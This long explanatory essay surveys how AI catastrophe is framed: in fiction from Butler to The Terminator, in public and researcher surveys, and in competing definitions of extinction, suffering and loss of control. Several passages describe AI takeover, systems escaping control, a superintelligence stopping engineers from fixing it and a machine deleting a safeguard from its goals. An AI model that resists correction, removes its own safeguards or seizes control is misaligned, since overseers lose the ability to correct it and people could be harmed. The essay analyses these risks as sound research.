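# How AI risk is framed in public: extinction, suffering and loss of autonomy

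## The outcomes people fear from AI and the stories behind them

"Killed or enslaved" is a stock phrase for what could happen to people if artificial intelligence (AI) became much more capable than they are, but it combines two quite different outcomes. A machine could kill everyone for reasons unrelated to people, for instance because they were in the way of something else it was doing. It would enslave people only if it had a use for them, and writers on AI disagree about whether a very capable machine would have any use for human labour. Someone can therefore think death fairly likely and slavery close to impossible, which a single probability for the whole phrase hides. The remedies also differ. A reliable off switch would help against a machine that attacks, but would do little for a society so dependent on its machines that nobody dared to use it.

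Four outcomes cover most of what people have in mind. One is that everyone dies. The campaign group behind ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* means this literally: "everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die". Another is that machines keep people alive in misery. Or machines might rule people, or keep them like pets, perhaps in comfort but with no way for people to take charge again. The remaining outcome involves no seizure of power: people hand over their affairs bit by bit until they no longer steer anything that matters. (Researchers' own terms cut across this list. "Existential risk" takes in any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and "suffering risk" means suffering on a scale far beyond any in history.)

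The same outcome can have different causes. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has worked on the slow handover of control to AI thinks humanity could go extinct quickly, through a "rogue AI" event, or more gradually. So handing over control can be a bad outcome in itself, and it can also lead to extinction.

Many of these scenarios involve a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Definitions vary a little. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) require it to surpass humans emotionally and practically as well as cognitively, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes economic, scientific and military capacities. Campanella (2024) explains the worry through the "gorilla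 problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the human line, and gorillas became marginal in a world run by a more intelligent species.

Misaligned AI pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It need not be malicious. If a company rewards a system for the hours people spend watching videos, the system may learn to show them whatever keeps them agitated, even though nobody intended that. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that engineers can fix, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them. The slow handover requires neither misalignment nor superintelligence, since people could come to depend on ordinary systems that do exactly as they are told.

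### What a frame is

A speaker who warns about AI has to choose which of these outcomes to emphasize. Choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize is called framing, and it can change how people judge the issue even when the facts are the same. Sociologists use the word "frame" more broadly. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, which combines millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat frames as shared schemas through which people make sense of the world and act. In their account, professionals, users and journalists compete to promote the frames they favour.

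Political scientists distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words, as when a butcher labels the same mince "90% lean" or "10% fat". A shopper who knows that one label implies the other has no good reason to prefer either. Emphasis framing stresses different facts about the same subject. In a leaflet about a proposed bypass, the council might write about the ten minutes drivers will save, while protesters write about the woodland that builders will cut down in theirs. Both leaflets can be accurate.

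Warnings about AI mostly differ in what they emphasize. "Everyone could die" and "people could lose control of their future" describe different outcomes, because people could lose control and all live. An audience that reacts differently to the two warnings may be responding to different claims, so its reaction is harder to call a bias than a different reaction to two labels for the same mince.

### The stories

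*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces stories of artificial servants back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help in his forge. The fear that such creations would supersede their makers appears in a smaller group of modern works. The people in these works meet more mixed fates than the works' reputations suggest.

The picture of humans as livestock or pets goes back at least to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper signed "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to humans took the place of natural selection, and he predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and breeding, and people would probably be better off than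 in their present wild state. Butler nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed. If that was impossible, he wrote, then people were already in servitude and had accepted it. It's hard to tell how much of this is a joke, since Butler also looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines, but the argument is coherent.

Nine years later, Butler reworked the letter into a novel, *Erewhon*, in which machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". Cellarius himself puts forward the comfortable prospect in the letter, whereas the novel's imaginary writer attributes it to other people and calls it a dishonourable future. This writer objects to the loss of human standing and hardly mentions pain. He also sees that a sudden end to steam power would bring anarchy, because the population has grown to depend on it, so the choice is between much suffering now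 and slow supersession later. Butler's humans end up as pets because they handed over their affairs, not because they were conquered.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, had Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in mind in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) describes two BBC radio talks in which Turing discussed the future of thinking machines. In one, he supposed that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think at all, and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as *Erewhon* describes. The reference is to machines that rule people and keep them alive, although out of context the remark sounds like a forecast of extinction. In the other talk, Turing compared the prospect to being superseded by the pig or the rat, said that humans would feel "greatly humbled", and thought that the danger, if it came,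 would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Gonçalves reads all this as satire with a serious point, aimed largely at intellectuals who feared for their own position. On that reading, Turing believed such machines were possible but hoped they would spread power more widely. That makes the remark weak evidence that he was sounding an alarm, although he did allow that the prospect could "give us anxiety".

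*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that was filmed in 1970, is a Cold War story about rule by a machine. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to hold humanity hostage, offering an end to war and famine in exchange for obedience. Most people survive, and the film leaves open whether many of them would object to being ruled this way.

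Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", is the classic story of humanity being slaughtered by its own creations. Its robots, artificial workers made of flesh and skin, issue an order to "kill all mankind" but spare the factories and railways. They leave only one man alive, a builder named Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do, and their leader tells him, "You will serve us!" The play therefore includes both outcomes in "killed or enslaved", though only one man is enslaved. It also includes a slow decline that most summaries leave out. Before the revolt, women had stopped having children, which one character attributes to human beings no longer being needed for the world's work. The characters disagree about what caused the catastrophe. A scientist blames his own secret changes to the robots' temperament, while the firm's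 business manager blames the sheer number of robots, which customers' demand had driven up.

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are now the usual shorthand for killer AI. Skynet, a military computer, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. Agar and Vilaça use it as their main example of an extinction threat with a special hold on the imagination, and they argue that this hold distorts people's judgement of risk. They cite the moment in *Terminator 2* (1991) when Skynet becomes self-aware and launches missiles at Russia. The series is an odd example of extinction, though, because humans survive, fight back and are winning. In the first film, a soldier from the future recalls that the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies, so this story too includes some slavery alongside the mass killing.

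The standard reference for the fear that AI will keep people in misery is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). A computer that grew out of the great powers' war machines has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years and will not allow to die. It hates humans for making it able to think but unable to do anything worthwhile with thought. Death is an escape in this story, so the narrator helps to kill his companions, and the computer then remakes him as a creature that cannot harm itself. The suffering is extreme but has only five victims, whereas researchers who worry about suffering from AI mostly have vast numbers in mind.

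*The Matrix* (1999) is harder to classify. Machines grow people in pods as a source of energy and feed their minds a simulation of ordinary life. Nearly the whole species is captive and has no say over its real situation, but most people don't know this and are no more miserable than people with ordinary office jobs. One of the machines' agents says that an earlier, painless version of the simulation failed because people would not accept it.

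Two early stories depict the slow handover in different ways. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. The Machine has no plan to rule them. Each worker understands only a small part of it, and nobody understands the whole. As its services decay, people complain at first and then get used to it. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. The coercion in the story comes through human committees, which can expel a dissenter to die on the surface. When the Machine finally fails, the people who depend on it die, so an off switch would not have saved them. One character insists that others survive outside.

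In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots faithfully follow their instructions "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Because tools, cars and sports all carry some danger, the robots forbid them, and they perform brain surgery on people whom the new life makes unhappy so that they feel content. The inventor wanted to prevent another war, and he succeeded. The story is a clear early illustration of misalignment, since the machines pursue the aim their maker wrote down and bring about a result he would have tried hard to prevent. It also shows that people can welcome a service at first and later lose control of their lives to it.

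### Hopes, fears and a British survey

Some of these works fit a pattern described by Cave and Dihal (2019) in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, with control linking each hope to a matching fear. The hope of a much longer life ("immortality") is paired with the fear of losing one's identity ("inhumanity"), and the hope of a life free of work ("ease") with the fear of becoming redundant ("obsolescence"). The hope that machines will fulfil every desire ("gratification") is paired with the fear that people will no longer need each other ("alienation"), and the hope of power over others through AI ("dominance") with the fear that it will turn on its owners ("uprising").

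The category "uprising" covers Čapek's massacre, Ellison's torture chamber and the rule of Colossus. The classification divides the slow handover more finely, into obsolescence and alienation, each of which describes part of what Forster imagined.

Cave and Dihal, with Coughlan, then tested the eight ideas on the British public in *Scary Robots* (2019). Their online survey of 1,078 people from a market research panel was weighted to represent the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the further questions. They rated each idea from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

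| Idea put to respondents | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more daily tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
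| Obsolescence: we over-rely on machines, which replace humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Six of the eight ideas worried more people than they excited, including two that the researchers had classed as hopes. Ideas about dependence and replacement worried people most, slightly more than uprising did. The figures for these two ideas, obsolescence and alienation, are slightly imprecise because the obsolescence question mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged under alienation. Many people also felt powerless. One respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?", and 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

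Respondents to the uprising question read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It didn't mention anyone being killed, tortured or ruled, so the 45% who were concerned could have had any of those outcomes in mind, or just Turing's humiliation. Three years earlier, the British Science Association had asked a more specific question. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36% believed AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, though that wording could cover either a massacre or a slow decline.

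The survey results leave open whether films give people these fears. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People can absorb an image without naming its source, however, so these answers don't rule out an influence from films. More men than women had heard of the uprising idea (48.0% against 39.3%), which the researchers suggest may be because science fiction has long been aimed at adolescent boys. People of lower social grade had heard of it less often than others, which surprised the researchers because tabloid newspapers often illustrate AI stories with a picture of the Terminator.

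The survey predates ChatGPT, and people have since become more familiar with AI but no less worried about it. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government tracker survey from after chatbots came into wide use, found that a third of the public reported using one at least monthly and that understanding of AI had risen. But a growing proportion expected AI to do society more harm than good, and "scary" was still among the common words for it. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, a later survey from King's College London found that people were worried about jobs, especially at entry level, and that two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if it slowed development.

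## How researchers define extinction, suffering and loss of control

Researchers who want to compare outcomes need a more exact definition than computers becoming "more powerful than us". Most build on the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called a risk existential if it could wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

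Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A recession is local and "endurable", a genocide is local and "terminal", and an existential risk is global and terminal. His examples of terminal harm include not only death but also a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. So the phrase "killed or enslaved" has some logic, because either fate permanently ends the life its victims hoped to lead. A worldwide tyranny on Nazi lines that lasted only ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover.

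He then divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into something far more capable, which he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a small part of what would be possible and desirable, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses what made it valuable. A badly designed superintelligence can cause two of these. If it were told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked, which would be a bang. If it took over and pursued some other faulty goal, the result could be a shriek.

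Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) adjusted both halves of the definition. He specified that extinction had to be "premature", since the universe will eventually be unable to support life, and that the potential at stake was "for desirable future development". He also introduced new classes based on technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity (human extinction) or survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation). It might also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realization), or start well but later lose everything (subsequent ruination).

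Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science and technology, so machines could qualify. If machines killed every human and built their own civilization, intelligent life from Earth would continue. The result would be a "flawed realization" if the machines had no conscious experience, because their civilization would be rich and capable but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. If they were conscious and flourishing, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe. ControlAI would call both cases extinction, because it defines extinction as everyone on Earth dying.

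Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or an unrecoverable dystopia. In such a dystopia, civilization remains intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Its inhabitants may not object to it, since Ord allows for dystopias that people choose, for instance by replacing themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing. As Convergence Analysis notes, he doesn't mean that only humans count, and his "humanity" leaves room for animals and for successors to our species. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called extinction the "most striking and most graspable" form of existential risk, which may partly explain why the other forms get less attention.

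### Losing control

Loss of control is a term from AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition doesn't specify what happens to people, since a system beyond control might kill everyone or have little effect. Disempowerment is narrower because people survive but permanently lose power. It can happen without a system escaping control, for example if people gradually hand over their affairs to AI.

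Whether comfortable captivity would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much it matters that people steer their own future. Bostrom's examples of flawed realization include a world with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. That ingredient could be autonomy or purpose. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists loss of purpose as a separate category alongside extinction and suffering. He calls it "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. People would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but machines would do everything better and nobody would have anything useful left to do. Half the respondents in the British survey had a similar worry about obsolescence.

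### Suffering on a vast scale

The most severe category on Bostrom's 2013 scale of severity is "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. He noted in a footnote that the scale could be extended to states much worse than death, which he suggested calling "hellish", but he did not explore that possibility.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, criticizes the usual definition of existential risk for grouping events that cause vast suffering with events that only cause extinction. The essay credits the term "suffering risk" largely to Brian Tomasik. It defines suffering risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering already expected in the future.

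An older definition set a fixed threshold. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) required severe suffering that would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) also referred to severe suffering "on an astronomical scale". The fixed and relative definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose the future will contain a trillion times as much suffering as all of history, whatever anyone does. An event that added ten times as much as all of history would meet the fixed threshold but hardly change the total, so the relative definition would exclude it. However, the relative definition depends on a forecast, so two people who agree on how much suffering an event would add can disagree about whether it is a suffering risk because they expect different futures.

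Cruelty is only one possible cause of such suffering. Tobias Baumann, another researcher in this field, distinguishes suffering that someone intends, suffering that comes as a by-product and suffering that arises naturally. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts the same division. Daniel worries most about by-products and conflict. The first artificial minds able to feel might be unable to use language, so their makers could hurt huge numbers of them without noticing. Or a machine with the goal of making paperclips might create "worker" programs that learn through something like pain. Daniel's example of conflict comes from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician wants a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few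 seconds. He wants her to obey and has no wish for her to suffer. Such treatment could amount to a suffering risk only if it had a great many victims.

### Where the categories overlap

Some writers treat suffering risks as one kind of existential risk. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish argue that vast suffering would drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. Daniel introduced suffering risks in the same way but later added that a suffering catastrophe might not count as an existential one for everyone. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, some people would say that humanity had fulfilled its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more lopsided example, a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy would be one in ten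 billion, but they would still far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

The table applies the definitions to some possible futures.

| Future | Every human dies | Existential catastrophe | Suffering catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine kills everyone and makes nothing that can feel | Yes | Yes | No |
| A machine kills everyone, then runs vast numbers of suffering digital minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
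| A world dictatorship keeps most people in misery for good | No | Yes | Depends on the scale, and on how much suffering to expect otherwise |
| Machines keep people as comfortable pets for good | No | Depends on how much self-rule matters | No |
| Happy, conscious machines take the place of humans, who die out | Yes | Depends on whether such successors are good enough | No |
| 10³⁵ happy beings share the future with 10²⁵ unhappy ones | No | No, on most views | Yes |

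Ellison's torture chamber belongs near the top of the table because it is an existential catastrophe but has too few victims to be a suffering risk. Butler's pets are in the fourth row. The imaginary writer in *Erewhon* calls their future dishonourable, and so would presumably count it as an existential catastrophe.

### Should the definition contain a value judgement?

Several entries in the table depend on what a person thinks makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that this dependence is a serious fault in the idea of existential risk. They say that a definition based on lost value ties the whole field to the values of whoever uses it, and that in practice those values have been unusual. They name total utilitarianism (seeking the largest possible sum of well-being), transhumanism (hoping for improved successors to present humans) and a strong form of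 longtermism (putting effects on the far future first). In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Their best example is permanent stagnation. If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Many people would find this classification absurd, and some would be glad to live in such a world.

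Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's plan for the future circular. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk first and then take its time working out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". But nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp would rather have some researchers study how likely catastrophes and human extinction are, and others study the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They add that journalists keep reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a one in six chance of extinction, and they blame the present vocabulary for the confusion.

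Bostrom had already conceded that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept, like "democracy". He wrote that human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, but flawed realization and subsequent ruination do not. He argued that people can still agree on clear cases, since hardly anyone would defend a future in which a small population ekes out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. This reply works better for dystopia than for stagnation. Anyone can check whether a society has stopped short of technological maturity, but counting that as a catastrophe is a value judgement, which Cremer and Kemp dispute.

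A fuller reply is available in Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Defining the subject as extinction alone, she argues, leaves out outcomes that worry the same researchers for the same reasons, such as a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live very badly. Some people doubt that extinction would be so terrible, and even they are likely to want a word for that. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. In outline, an event counts if

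value expected before − value expected after > α × (value expected before − value expected if humanity died out at once, painlessly)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Take some invented numbers. If the future is worth 100 before a takeover by AI, 20 after it, and 0 if everyone dies, the takeover destroys 80% of the value. With α at 50% it is an existential catastrophe, and with α at 90% it isn't. Greaves regards either setting as reasonable and thinks the vagueness suits a vague concept. The formula doesn't specify what "value" is, so a utilitarian and someone who cares mainly about freedom can both use it, though they will often get different answers.

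Greaves also examines a case that bears on loss of control, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make its rule permanent. Its subjects hope to overthrow it until they discover the truth. If "value expected after" meant what people expect once they learn of an event, the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, because that is when they lose hope. Greaves prefers to ask what an event causes, which makes the takeover the catastrophe, even though people didn't know it at the time. Calling a regime permanent is always a forecast, and the people living under it may be badly placed to make one.

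Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument about public communication, because an estimate of existential catastrophe should not be presented as an estimate of extinction. Their separation works less well for research. A permanent tyranny lies outside extinction risk, and researchers cannot explain why it should be studied without saying what is bad about it. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this, since they suggest that researchers begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

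### Which outcome is worst

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilization might then last for a billion years.

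Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth, on average, a hundred million lives. Including space settlements and minds that run on computers raises the total to 10⁵² lives. On this view, extinction is bad almost entirely because it prevents future lives.

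The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by good arguments and without pressure, to stop having children, and the species faded away over 120 years. Torres would find nothing to regret here, because he thinks extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out involves suffering or cuts lives short. Someone who agrees with Parfit would think it nearly as bad as killing everyone, because the same future is lost. A smaller group, including the philosopher David Benatar, thinks it would be better if humans no longer existed, although most of them reject killing as a way to get there. These disagreements matter less for a warning that AI could kill everybody, because the violent deaths of eight billion people would be terrible on nearly every view.

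The Center on Long-Term Risk, which gives suffering special weight, likens preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets on the future. A few tickets win something like utopia, many win happiness with some serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether preventing extinction is worthwhile depends on what the Center calls a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who expects ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but thinks it takes a hundred to make up for one, would consider survival a bad bet. The Center expects more happiness than suffering on average across possible futures, but most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so a typical future is less likely to be a happy one. Some of its colleagues in philanthropy had estimated a million units of happiness for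 each unit of suffering, which the Center calls far too high. It also urges people who share its priorities to cooperate with those working to prevent extinction.

Loss of control is harder to rank. If a good life consists of pleasant experiences, happy captivity could be far better than extinction and perhaps better than the present. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, values the human future as a network of shared projects, such as building a more just society or understanding the world. People whose machines decided everything could be comfortable, but those projects would probably no longer be theirs.

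### A worked example

Daniel, who supports work to prevent suffering risks, says they are by definition the worst risks in scope and severity, but that this alone doesn't make them the top priority. He says priorities also depend on how likely a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it and how many people are already trying.

Some invented numbers show how likelihood and badness trade off. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and a badness of 1, and extreme suffering on a vast scale has a 0.1% chance and a badness of *k*. Multiplying chance by badness gives 0.1 for extinction and 0.001 × *k* for suffering, so suffering is the larger concern only if *k* exceeds 100, meaning it is more than 100 times as bad as extinction.

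Even for an outcome people call worse than death, a *k* above 100 is a demanding requirement if both that outcome and extinction are compared with a good future. Extinction loses all the happy lives the good future would have contained. A terrible future with the same number of miserable lives loses those happy lives too and adds the misery. If one miserable life is as bad as one happy life is good, the second loss is twice the first, so *k* is 2 and extinction remains the larger concern by a factor of fifty. For *k* to exceed 100, one miserable life would have to count for more than 99 happy ones.

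Now suppose that someone sees no loss in happy lives that never begin, but does count the misery of anyone who comes to exist. Extinction then costs about eight billion violent deaths. If a terrible future contained Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, and each was as bad as one of those deaths, *k* would be over a million. Nothing about AI has changed between the two calculations. (For someone who thinks it would be good if humans died out peacefully, even the badness of 1 needs an argument.)

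The comparison is just as sensitive to the probabilities. If the true chance of the terrible future were 0.01%, *k* would have to exceed 1,000. The example also treats the outcomes as separate, although a machine could kill everyone and then create suffering minds. It also leaves out how much effort could reduce each risk. If the same effort could either cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% or halve the chance of vast suffering, it would be better spent on suffering once *k* passed 20. If no effort could reduce the chance of vast suffering, there would be no reason to work on it, however large *k* was.

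### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

Some measures affect the risk of extinction much more than the risk of long-lasting suffering, or the reverse. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligence that shuts down by default after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would end long-lasting suffering. Disaster shelters might help people survive without reducing suffering in the future that follows.

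Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a more developed proposal on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. He argued that designers should make an AI very different from any that would produce an outcome worse than death. He called such outcomes "hyperexistential", a word that the Center on Long-Term Risk traces in a similar form to Bostrom. In his view, a machine with a complete and accurate description of what people value also has a complete description of what they dread, so one error that made it minimize what it should maximize could turn the best possible machine into the worst. A machine built for a limited task has no such description, so if its goal went wrong, it might still kill everyone but would be much less likely to produce torment.

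Small versions of this error have already happened. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model on human ratings. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it, still in fluent English, while the researchers slept. The mistake did no harm, but the instructions to the raters had given the model a more precise guide to what they disliked than it would otherwise have had.

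Yudkowsky considered a simple safeguard: give the machine one extra thing to avoid above all else, such as a sheet of paper with a meaningless code on it. If the machine's goals were reversed, it would then fill the universe with paper instead of realizing people's worst fears. He doubted that this would work. The extra clause would be the only reason anyone might produce the paper, so a machine able to revise its own goals would have reason to delete the clause.

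Keeping a safe distance may therefore reduce the chance of a very good future, since a machine that knows less about human values may be less able to bring one about. How much of that chance someone would give up depends on the value they assign to *k*. They would give up very little if they put it at 2, and might give up nearly all of it at a million.

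## Whether an AI that took power would kill, keep or enslave people

The best-known estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe combine two outcomes. They come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, assigned at random.

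| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the last row, the people who read about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the others. This is odd because losing control is only one way for AI to ruin humanity's prospects, so ruin by that route cannot be more likely than ruin by AI in general. Perhaps a named cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

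These answers don't show how many researchers expect people to die. One researcher who answers 5% may mean a 5% chance that everyone dies, while another may mean a 5% chance that machines keep people alive in permanent captivity. Another question, which nearly every respondent answered, doesn't separate the two either. It asked how likely machines that outperform human workers at everything were to have "extremely bad" long-run results, and gave extinction only as an example. The median answer was again 5% (mean 9%).

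People who repeat the figures tend to leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes the 14.4% as "extinction risk". Even Grace and colleagues present their results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

Critics also thought the numbers were too high, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, so people already alarmed about AI might have been overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines also had a median of 5%. That is a good answer to the worry about alarmed volunteers, but someone who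 has hardly thought about a question may say 5% just to mean "small". Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". A team at University College London has since asked over 4,000 AI researchers a different question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not show a profession fixated on existential threats. But an open question measures what comes to mind first, and someone can worry most about misinformation while also giving extinction a 5% chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic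 risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They could hold that view because of either outcome or for other reasons.

The closest thing to a newer estimate of deaths is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These forecasts cover only deaths, so they exclude a permanent takeover that killed no one but include a disaster that killed one person in eight, even if humanity recovered.

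The 2023 wording is still in use. The organizers of a public event at Harvard adapted it for their audience, whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) attributes much of the gap between that and the researchers' 5% to who chose to attend. The audience's answers don't separate death from disempowerment either.

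### P(doom)

P(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, is even vaguer, because each person decides what "doom" includes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) takes it to mean the probability of human extinction and objects that no data support such figures. The main text of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also defines it as the probability of extinction, but a footnote quotes a wider definition from Wikipedia, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that some people mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment, and that many give no time limit. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists him at 50%.

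The same list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, at 46%. In 2023, he gave that as his probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI able to make human labour obsolete. He put an AI takeover at 22%, and the death of most humans within those ten years at 20%, with about half of that 20% coming from takeover. A journalist could have reported any of these three figures as his P(doom).

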